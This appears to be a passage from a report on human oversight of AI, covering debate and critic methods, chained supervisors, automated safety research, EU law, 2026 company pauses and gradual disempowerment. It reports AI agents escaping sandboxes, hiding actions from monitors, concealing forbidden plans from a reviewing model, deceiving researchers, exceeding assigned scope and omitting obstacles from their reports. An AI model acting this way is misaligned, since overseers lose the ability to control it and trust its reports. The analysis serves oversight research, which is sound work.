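Reversible steps are slower, because the firm must keep copies, run trials or delay a change until someone has seen its effects. Some actions, such as publishing private data, cannot be reversed. Even when an action is reversible, someone has to notice the damage while they can still undo it.

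We can use the example from the off-switch game to calculate how much a reviewer loses by refusing whatever she doesn't understand. Good actions were worth +10 and bad ones −50. Suppose she understands 60 per cent of an agent's proposals, judges those perfectly, and refuses the rest. If one proposal in ten is bad, the average value is 5.4, compared with 4 for letting everything through. If only one in 100 is bad, the average is about 5.9, compared with 9.4 for letting everything through. But if that one bad action is worth −3,000, letting everything through loses about 20 per proposal on average, while her rule still yields about 5.9.

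Refusing what one doesn't understand is therefore a good rule where failures could be catastrophic, but elsewhere it gives up a lot of value. The loss grows as systems improve, because the reviewer understands a smaller share of what they propose. If she understood only 20 per cent, the rule would yield about 2 per action.

The calculation also holds only if she knows which proposals she understands. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' second study became more confident in wrong answers after 20 minutes of research, so many of them would have approved work that they should refuse under this rule. A firm can make the rule depend less on the reviewer's confidence by deciding beforehand what evidence each kind of action requires. For a deletion, a list of where the copies are would be enough, even if the programmer can't follow the agent's reasoning.

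## Using AI to help people judge stronger AI

A reviewer who can't follow an agent's work could ask another AI to help her check it. Researchers call this scalable oversight. AI does most of the checking, and a person makes a few judgements that the rest of the checking depends on.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much help a human judge needs. She can do some tasks herself, such as labelling photographs. She can judge others without being able to do them, such as a robot's backflip. In harder tasks, an answer may have flaws too subtle for her to find, so she needs something else to point them out. If that criticism is wrong in a way she can't see, she needs criticism of the criticism, and so on.

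### A critic that points out flaws

In the simplest method, one model proposes an answer or action, and a second model describes the most serious flaw it can find. The reviewer then checks whether the flaw is real. If the first model proposes deleting "old-backup", the second might name three invoices that seem to have no other copy. The programmer might never have thought to look for other copies, but she could search for them in a minute.

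Two OpenAI experiments suggest that AI can help people judge AI output. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues found that people who read a model's criticisms spotted about 50 per cent more flaws in summaries. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues trained a model to find bugs in code. It caught more than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones, so part of their contribution was to reject its mistaken criticisms.

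That job becomes harder when real faults are rare. Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 proposals are bad. The critic finds a real flaw in 8 of them, and a plausible but imaginary one in 99 of the 990 good proposals. The reviewer gets 107 objections, of which 8 are real. If she accepts them all, she blocks 99 good proposals, and if she gets into the habit of dismissing them, she will dismiss some of the 8. A lack of objections also doesn't prove that a proposal is good, because the critic missed two of the bad ones.

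### Two AIs argue before a human judge

Debate adds an opponent that can answer the criticism. Two AI systems receive the same question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Developers train both systems to win.

In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters argue about where to go on holiday, one for Alaska and the other for Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that an express service takes two weeks. If the Alaska debater has no answer, Bali wins, and the judge never hears about beaches or temperatures. If both debaters chose their strongest points, this one line of argument is evidence about how all the others would have ended.

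The theoretical case for debate replaces the person with a simple program, *H*, that works quickly and never makes a mistake. By itself, *H* can answer only easy questions. If one AI can show it evidence *x*, it can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check, like a completed sudoku. If a second AI can reply with *y*, it can settle whether some claim survives every possible reply:

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*)

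This means "there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, the judge accepts the answer to question *q*". Each extra round lets the debaters settle harder questions. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect debaters can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. This class includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of moves.

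A weak judge can settle a dispute over a count of prime numbers without doing the whole count. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500, and Bob disagrees. Alice must also say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half, and the judge checks that the two figures add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the figures is wrong too, and Bob points to a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 splits, they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has done some addition and one test instead of a million tests.

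*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge can generally get by with few checks. For essentially the same class of problems, the number of points the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's size, so doubling the size adds a fixed number of checks.

Irving and colleagues describe the comparison with complexity theory as an analogy. The comparison assumes perfect debaters and a judge who makes no errors. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies a related arrangement, in which a person questions one model and may carry out a check incorrectly. Its guarantees depend on how often the person makes such errors. If a debate depended on 20 checks, a judge who got each one wrong 3 per cent of the time would get all 20 right only 54 per cent of the time.

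The hope that debate will favour honesty also depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Arithmetic guarantees this when the debate is about counting primes, because if the total is wrong, the count for at least one half of the range must be wrong too. There is no such guarantee in a dispute about a company's accounts or a new drug.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

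Bob can refute Alice because he can count the primes in each half. Suppose instead that she gives a 100-step argument for a false conclusion and doesn't know which step is wrong. Bob has good reason to think the conclusion is false, but he can't find the faulty step either. If he has to guess, he has a 1 per cent chance of being right.

Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that the honest debater can only guess where the false claim is, and so can't efficiently show it to the judge. The judge has no good rule for such cases, because accepting every unrefuted argument lets the liar win, while rejecting every long argument means also rejecting the true conclusions that need one.

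Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2025 in which one debater breaks the claim into parts and the other, Bob, gives a probability for each part. Bob no longer has to identify the wrong step. He could say that each of the 100 steps is 97 per cent likely to be right. If their errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is only about 5 per cent. The proof holds only if tiny changes in these probabilities don't affect the verdict, and some real arguments may not meet that condition.

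*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the AI systems work together, instead of competing, to reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that a weak judge can verify. This removes the reward for winning with a bad argument, but it also removes some of the protection of having an opponent with a reason to expose bad arguments.

### How well people judge debates

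In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell wrote that a "major source of uncertainty" was whether people would give good answers when AI training depends on them. They thought machine-learning experiments could do little to settle this, and proposed experiments in which people played both the debaters and the judge.

Irving and Askell suspected that debate amplifies a judge's strengths and weaknesses. A judge who changes her mind when someone exposes a bias could reach conclusions far beyond her own ability, but one who welcomes arguments that flatter her bias would reward debaters for supplying them. There may therefore be a threshold of ability above which debate works and below which it does harm, and nobody knew whether people were above it. Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could find or train "superjudges", much as others had identified unusually accurate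 forecasters.

In an informal trial, two experts, one honest and one lying, debated a question in computer science in front of a layperson. The layperson believed the liar, having misunderstood the question, and the honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding. In a second debate, judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them identified the honest expert.

Later experiments had people judge debates about stories they couldn't read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues used human debaters. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after questioning a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In 2024 Khan and colleagues used AI debaters, and human judges scored 88 per cent, compared with 60 per cent without help. The debaters could show judges verified quotations from the story to compare with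 their claims. These debaters knew more than the judges but didn't necessarily reason better, so the results are weaker evidence about systems that do. Shah and colleagues mention a study in which judges with no programming experience assessed debates about code, with mostly negative results.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the newest experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, without hiding any text from the judges. They tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Some participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Others questioned a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer. The table gives the share of correct choices.

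| Arrangement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Single AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question about a related statement | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, before discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Only the gains in the second and last rows were statistically significant. The last row combines answers already given by people in other groups. Discussion after the debate added almost nothing, so a firm with several reviewers might do better to count their separate votes.

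The gain of 16 points is less impressive than it looks, because the group started below chance and some of the rise may just be a return towards 50 per cent. The percentages imply a group of 92 people, and their final score has a 95 per cent interval of about 47 to 67 per cent. Adding the two discussion groups gives a firmer result, with about 59 per cent of roughly 324 people right after reading a debate. That is better than chance, but a judge who is wrong about 40 per cent of the time is too unreliable to decide whether an AI system should act.

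After people read a debate, their confidence was some guide to whether they were right. Those who were at least 85 per cent confident chose correctly three quarters of the time, but they gave only 28 per cent of the answers. The single adviser made people more confident but no more accurate.

Replacing the human judge with a cheaper AI model didn't reliably help. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, from 72 to 48 per cent. Carro and colleagues cite a possible reason from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). In that study, a critic's arguments helped an AI judge only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

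The debaters in these studies had not been trained to persuade these judges. In other work that Carro and colleagues summarise, training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Another team found that debate training led to less gaming of the reward than a standard method that uses AI feedback. No one has reported an equivalent experiment in which human judges face debaters that have practised on thousands of people like them.

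Even in an honest debate, the judge has to understand the question, follow the argument to its last disputed point and judge that point on its merits, whatever she believed beforehand. Irving and colleagues add a rule that a debater who makes one moving argument and one misleading one should lose once the opponent exposes the misleading one. People may find this rule unnatural, since they may still want to side with the moving argument.

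### A chain of supervisors

The judge may be too far behind the strongest system to follow even its debates. Nested oversight tries to close this gap in steps. People check a modest AI system until they trust it. That system supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate how often such a chain would hold. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which supervises, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Each player has an Elo rating, the measure that chess uses. If the Houdini's rating in the game is *D* points above the Guard's, the Guard's chance of winning is

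1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

Equal players each win half the time. The weaker player has about a 9 per cent chance of winning at a gap of 400 points and about a 1 per cent chance at 800.

Engels and colleagues relate a model's skill at a particular game to its general ability with a line that is flat at both ends. Below some level of ability, a player can't play at all, like a toddler at chess, and small improvements make no difference. Above a higher level, further ability doesn't help, as in noughts and crosses, where any two competent players draw. Between those levels, skill rises steadily with ability. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

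The researchers then had language models play four games against each other. They used the fitted lines to calculate how well the best possible chain would do against a Houdini whose general ability was 400 points above the first Guard's.

| Game | The Guard's task | Chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As five villagers, identify the one secret killer | 13.5% |
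| Backdoor Code | Spot harmful behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

These percentages measure something different from the 9 per cent in the Elo formula, although two of them are close to it. The formula gives the chance of winning a single contest, based on ratings in that game. The 400 points in the table are a gap in general ability, which may become a larger or smaller gap in the game, depending on how much ability helps each side. Each figure in the table is also the chance that every link holds, so with more than one link it is the product of several win probabilities.

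Suppose, as an invented example, that a game gives the Guard a 400-point lead over a Houdini of equal general ability, and that both sides gain one game point for each point of ability. Against a Houdini 800 points more able, the Guard is 400 points behind and wins 9 per cent of the time. If the firm splits the 800 points into a chain of four 200-point steps, each Guard is 200 points ahead and wins 76 per cent of the time. All four Guards win 33 per cent of the time (0.76⁴), so the chain does much better than a single Guard but still fails two times in three. If the Guard had no built-in lead, splitting the gap would make success less likely.

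The 51.7 per cent result for debate is also less encouraging than it seems. A judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so debate gave almost no protection. A more hopeful finding is that more capable judges did better in debate, while debaters gained almost nothing from being more capable. In Backdoor Code, greater capability helped the attackers more, mainly because more capable models were more likely to write a working backdoor.

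The risk of failure also builds up over time. If developers had to build a new chain for every generation of models, and each chain had a 95 per cent chance of holding, the chance that every chain had held would fall below half at the fourteenth generation.

Engels and colleagues measured single contests and multiplied the results, rather than running a complete chain. Multiplying assumes that one link's failure doesn't make the next more likely, but a supervisor that has missed a fault in its successor may pass on the same blind spot.

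Every player was a language model, including the judge in the debates and the narrator who decided whether the AI in Wargames had escaped. People may do worse than the Guards because they can get bored, trust a colleague who has been right all week, or have many other cases to read that day. They may also do better. Engels and colleagues think that many of the backdoors would be obvious to a person, and someone guarding a real company could call a colleague or cut the power. People have no Chatbot Arena rating, so the results can't show how large the gap is between a human supervisor and any model.

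People would still have two jobs in a real chain. They would have to establish that the first system deserves trust while it is weak enough for them to check. Then they would have to notice if a later system failed, even though they would be relying on reports from the systems they were checking. Planting known faults at each level would help with the second job, as it does with human reviewers.

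### AI systems that do the safety research

AI has also begun to do some of the safety research on other AI systems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten known faults to reduce, such as deception, flattery and making up facts. For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing ways to retrain a small model, running the training and comparing scores. The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a test the agents had never seen.

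For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and their ideas covered seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas. The automated score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. They see the result as support for having people choose the tests, AI search for methods, and people refine what it finds.

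In that arrangement, human judgement shifts to choosing the tests. The agents can't work on a fault that nobody has a test for, and they will pursue the wrong target if a test measures the wrong thing. Human judgement seems to matter less in choosing where to look, since starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

People also depended on AI to guard against cheating in the research. A monitor, also built from Opus 4.8, read each method's code before it ran. A later automated check of 1,601 attempts found cheating in 39. Most of those agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but some had tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. The count excludes any cheating that the checking model missed, and Chen and colleagues say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

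One test resembles a link in the chain that Engels and colleagues describe. Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65 per cent on an automated safety audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. However, the two models were very close in ability, and the audit covered only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

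### Better reasoning or misplaced trust

AI assistance can extend people's reasoning, or it can just move their trust from one AI system to another. Both happened in Carro and colleagues' experiment, where people who read a debate became somewhat more accurate, while people who consulted a single adviser only became more confident.

To tell the two apart, one can ask what would happen if the assistant were wrong and the reviewer made no mistakes. In the debate about primes, a false claim by either side leads to a number that she can test herself, so she doesn't have to trust either debater. If a critic says it found no flaw, its report is her only evidence. In a chain of supervisors, she checks the first system directly and relies on other systems' judgement for the rest.

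Assistance therefore extends human reasoning only to the extent that it can reduce a dispute to something a person can check. This is easy for a missing invoice, but may be impossible for a claim that a new training method will keep future models honest. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that even if no system tried to sabotage automated research on such questions, the work could look convincing but contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss. Developers would then be confident in an unsafe model. The automated researchers avoided most of this danger because they worked on faults that already had tests.

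Trusting an assistant can be reasonable, as it is with calculators, but people trust calculators because they have long found them to be right. For an AI critic or judge, a firm would have to gather that evidence deliberately, by planting errors in the assistant's answers and comparing how well reviewers do with and without its help. So far there is little such evidence for agents doing open-ended work, and according to the review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), it is too early to rank the methods for that use. Where a test shows that people judge some questions badly even with help, Irving and Askell advise accepting the limit and stopping AI systems from pretending to answer those questions.

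## Whether a human objection changes what happens

A reviewer can recognise a harmful action and still fail to prevent it. Her objection takes effect only if she has the authority to refuse, enough time, a working means of stopping the system, and a reason to use it. In the earlier formula, these determine *h*, the share of correct objections that take effect.

In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades after the pandemic led to exams being cancelled. About 40 per cent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, Ofqual asked for non-disclosure agreements.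 Students protested in the streets, and the government dropped the algorithm's grades four days after the A-level results came out. Although the students knew less about the algorithm than the advisers did, they had more influence over the ministers who could withdraw it.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers ("providers") to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include scoring loan applicants, ranking job candidates and marking exams. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system (the "deployer") to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

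Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and recruitment. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

Suppose a bank's loan officer thinks the system has wrongly rejected an applicant. Once the duties apply, the bank must give her the authority to overrule the system. But neither article sets a minimum time per case or stops the bank from paying her by the number of cases she closes. The rules normally wouldn't apply to the programmer's case, because a coding agent that deletes a firm's files isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

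Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they find nothing in its history to explain why it names only this one. They also think the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on too few, because the bias occurs at the deployer, where staff use the system every day.

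The duty is also hard to enforce. Proving that bias affected a decision requires knowing what an unbiased overseer would have decided, which often nobody knows. Laux and Ruschemeier want the Act's accompanying technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, and to hold both parties accountable. Awareness is probably a weak remedy anyway, since doctors with 20 hours of training in AI still did worse when the AI's recommendations contained errors.

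Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific laws. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

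The rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so organisations have a reason to add a person who changes nothing. Guidance from European regulators closes part of this loophole by counting human involvement only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed it further by holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on the score. The EDPS suggests that deployers go further and treat any system whose operators rely heavily on its recommendations as if it ran by itself.

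Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, objected to this whole approach in 2022. He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. He also argued that requiring oversight does harm, because it makes flawed systems look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that their form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

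A defender of the rules can reply that without them, many overseers would have no right to object. A loan officer with legal authority to overrule the system can cite that authority when her manager complains, and a rejected applicant has someone to appeal to. The AI Act also requires risk management, accuracy and record-keeping, so it doesn't rely on the overseer alone.

This answer is fair for the AI Act but weaker for Article 22, where a person's involvement can be what makes a decision lawful. An organisation that relies on a reviewer in this way should have evidence that she catches errors and that her objections succeed. It could get this evidence by planting errors for her to find and recording what happens after she objects.

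### Blame and reward

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the system and the company behind it.

An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in March 2018. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber for doing too little about complacency among its drivers. The company had earlier cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge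 Uber, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Vasquez was at fault, not merely a scapegoat. But Uber controlled the conditions that made her inattention likely, and punishing her did nothing to change them. The EDPS warns against adding a person to a system to deflect accountability for its decisions.

Blame also affects whether a reviewer objects. The EDPS notes that operators may hesitate to override a system for fear that it will prove right. If, as before, a good action is worth +10 to the firm and a bad one −50, the firm should refuse any action with more than a 17 per cent chance of being bad, but an operator who fears blame for a mistaken override may have an incentive to let some of those actions through.

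Suppose a reviewer loses 1 point, in arguments and delay, whenever she refuses an action. If she approves a bad action, she loses 20 points when someone traces it to her, which happens one time in ten, so she loses 2 points on average. She gains from refusing only if the action is more than 50 per cent likely to be bad, so she will approve an action with a 30 per cent chance of being bad, even if she has judged the odds perfectly.

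If the firm also pays her a bonus of 1 for each approval, she gains nothing by refusing even an action certain to be bad. If the firm instead pays no bonus and traces every bad approval to her, she should refuse anything with more than a 5 per cent chance of being bad, which blocks a lot of good work. Her threshold matches the firm's only if she loses 6 on average for each bad approval.

Few reviewers calculate like this, and many would refuse a harmful action on principle. Still, a firm can make refusing easier by not tying reviewers' pay to how many actions they approve, and by protecting them from punishment when a reasonable refusal turns out to be mistaken.

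### When AI companies stopped their own work

The people who can halt an AI model's training usually work for the company that hopes to sell the model, so they have a similar conflict of interest, though some of them halted training anyway in 2026.

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training for two weeks, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. It paused training of its most capable models again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

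During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company fixed the flaws, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October. The pause was useful because it exposed weaknesses that the original incident had not.

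But OpenAI itself decided when the repairs were good enough, and it announced the restart only on 23 October. A day earlier, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had reported further weaknesses, which they found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that neither organisation had verified this.

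In late September, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October, because of evidence from its own tests. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

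OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, so customers waited at most seven weeks longer for a new version. But the new model tends to omit known obstacles when reporting its work, which is close to one of the faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1. The objection therefore delayed a release but did not fully remove the problem that had prompted it.

Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks in the summer, after its models broke into real organisations during tests. In November it postponed training its next major model until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that no incident prompted this decision. Anthropic had raised the safety and security standards it wanted to meet before training, and it moved more than 100 additional employees to work on meeting them. Sambad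 English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

These decisions show that people in a competitive industry can say no and be heeded. The November delay is the most encouraging, because Anthropic acted before anything went wrong. But the companies made every decision voluntarily and can reverse any of them.

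Anthropic had shown this in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out when it will develop more powerful models. The old version committed it to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new one, it would pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones may simply overtake it. The delay in November doesn't show what Anthropic would do if it were behind its competitors. In September, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described Anthropic as winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he considered these reasons not to let the industry police itself.

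### Why one company can't easily stop alone

Suppose two firms each earn 100 while both keep human review. A firm that drops review takes 20 from its rival by working faster, but the extra accidents cost each firm 15. If one firm drops review, it earns 105 and its rival earns 65. If both drop it, each earns 70. Each firm therefore earns more by dropping review, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had kept it. A fine of more than 5 for dropping review would reverse the incentive, provided someone could detect the breach.

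The companies describe their own position in similar terms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of a commercially driven "race to the bottom" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

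On 30 November both companies proposed common rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for laws that would require risk assessments, independent testing, and evaluators working inside AI companies. The laws would also limit how far AI can speed up its own development and let regulators block a model's training or release. Amodei still rejects a general halt because he thinks that authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and that companies can build it safely.

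Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop its successors, but Sambad English reports that Anthropic itself will experiment with 14 days. The gap suggests how much difference a common rule could make. A company may reasonably want to learn from a short trial first, but the gap also fits the example of the two firms, in which neither can risk being much more careful than the other.

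Common rules don't remove the conflict of interest if the companies write them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi criticises Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry so that others copy its safety practices. He thinks this also encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that the practices they would copy are still inadequate. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, but thinks his company's record justifies the strategy.

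### How people could lose the power to object

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over society without any AI system rebelling or seizing power. Each step could be a sensible decision to give a task to a machine that does it better or more cheaply.

Competition removes people from decisions first. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* describes a hammer company whose owner would rather keep the staff. A rival replaces its workers with robots and its managers with AI agents, and sells cheaper hammers. The owner has to do the same or go out of business.

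The company then comes to depend on the machines. After a few years, nobody there may know how to make a hammer or run the supply chain. The owner still has the legal right to object, but switching the system off would close the factory.

Finally, institutions lose their reason to listen to people. Kulveit told CBS News that states need citizens because citizens pay taxes and fight in the army. Likewise, a company has to listen to workers who could strike. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions have served human interests reliably only because they needed people to take part. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies and replaced its soldiers with machines could ignore a protest like the one over the exam grades.

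Each part of this process makes the others harder to resist. Voters might want their government to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence elections and public opinion.

The pauses of 2026 partly contradict the argument, since the companies stopped despite fierce competition. But OpenAI lost only 11 days of training in its September pause, and nobody outside the company yet depended on the models it was developing.

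Historical evidence for the last step is mixed. Kulveit compares a future state run on AI to today's oil states, which he says tend to be authoritarian because they don't rely on most of their citizens for taxes. Political scientists disagree about how far oil causes authoritarian rule. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive the loss of one incentive if they are already in place.

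Critics can also point out that rich countries already look after many people who produce little, such as pensioners and the severely ill. But the state still needs the workers, voters and soldiers who care about those people, and nobody has seen how a state behaves when it needs hardly anyone.

A more hopeful objection is that people would have AI on their side. A good assistant could warn its user that a law would weaken her position and help her organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues think people might not notice the change or coordinate to stop it. Good assistants would make both easier, but a warning is of little use to the owner of the hammer factory, who already knows what is happening and can't afford to act alone.

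### Keeping people in charge

In a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman (2023) suggested that people could stay in charge of organisations run by AI if the AI systems asked for human approval before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing someone. He called this a leash, although the system would enforce the limit on itself.

Approval would require the person to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just click "OK". The system might need to teach her the background and then quiz her on it. This would deal with the careless approvals that come from long queues, but it would take much more of her time. She would also depend on the system's own lesson. If the lesson left out the firm's promise to keep the old invoices, she could pass the quiz and still approve the deletion.

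Schulman himself called the idea "deeply flawed". He expected heavy pressure to abandon it because it would slow organisations down, the same competitive pressure the leash was supposed to withstand. He was even more worried that regulators would extend it to protect jobs. He gave the example of New York's subway, where he said trains still had conductors because their union had lobbied for them. A law requiring human approval for too many actions would lose much of the benefit of AI and probably fill the approvers' days with trivial cases.

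In a lecture at Harvard on 22 October 2026, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said that many people in the industry have already given up on keeping humans in charge and assume that people will hand control of companies and governments to machines. Ball was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI, which published the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus*. He said people hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, though not all of them think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

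Ball offers no survey on how common the assumption is. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) gives one example, an unnamed employee of a large AI company who told her that permanent human disempowerment wasn't his preferred outcome but that he saw no alternative. One anecdote can't establish a consensus, but it illustrates a danger, because someone who could object has little reason to if he thinks the outcome is already settled.

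Some people reply that humanity doesn't control the world now, since nobody can decide for everyone. Ball accepts that there is no central control, but says humans collectively have more influence over events than anything else does. Others ask why people should keep that influence if machines would govern better. He answers that a citizen doesn't lose her standing because her neighbour has better judgement, and that people built civilisation and have to live with its mistakes. Like the earlier argument that people set the standard, his answer supports human authority over aims, not human approval of each decision.

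Ball's remedies are more controversial. *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a hostile article in the student publication The Harvard Salient, says he favoured agreements and incentives to keep companies from building the most dangerous systems, and would consider restricting knowledge of AI to a trusted few. The article objects that this would give enormous power to a small group that presumably includes his employer. The objection is serious even if the account is uncharitable. If only a few people can stop an AI system and nobody can stop them, humans are still in charge, but most people have no say.

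*People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, has since proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It argues that even a system with the right aims might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) adds that shared standards are meant to keep cautious companies from falling behind.

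OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is fairly easy to measure but is a poor guide to whether people can supervise a model. A new model might predict text no better than the last one and still be harder to control, because it works for longer without a break or reveals less of its reasoning. OpenAI partly allows for this by saying that the test for passing the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Someone other than the developer would have to judge the result and have the power to refuse approval.

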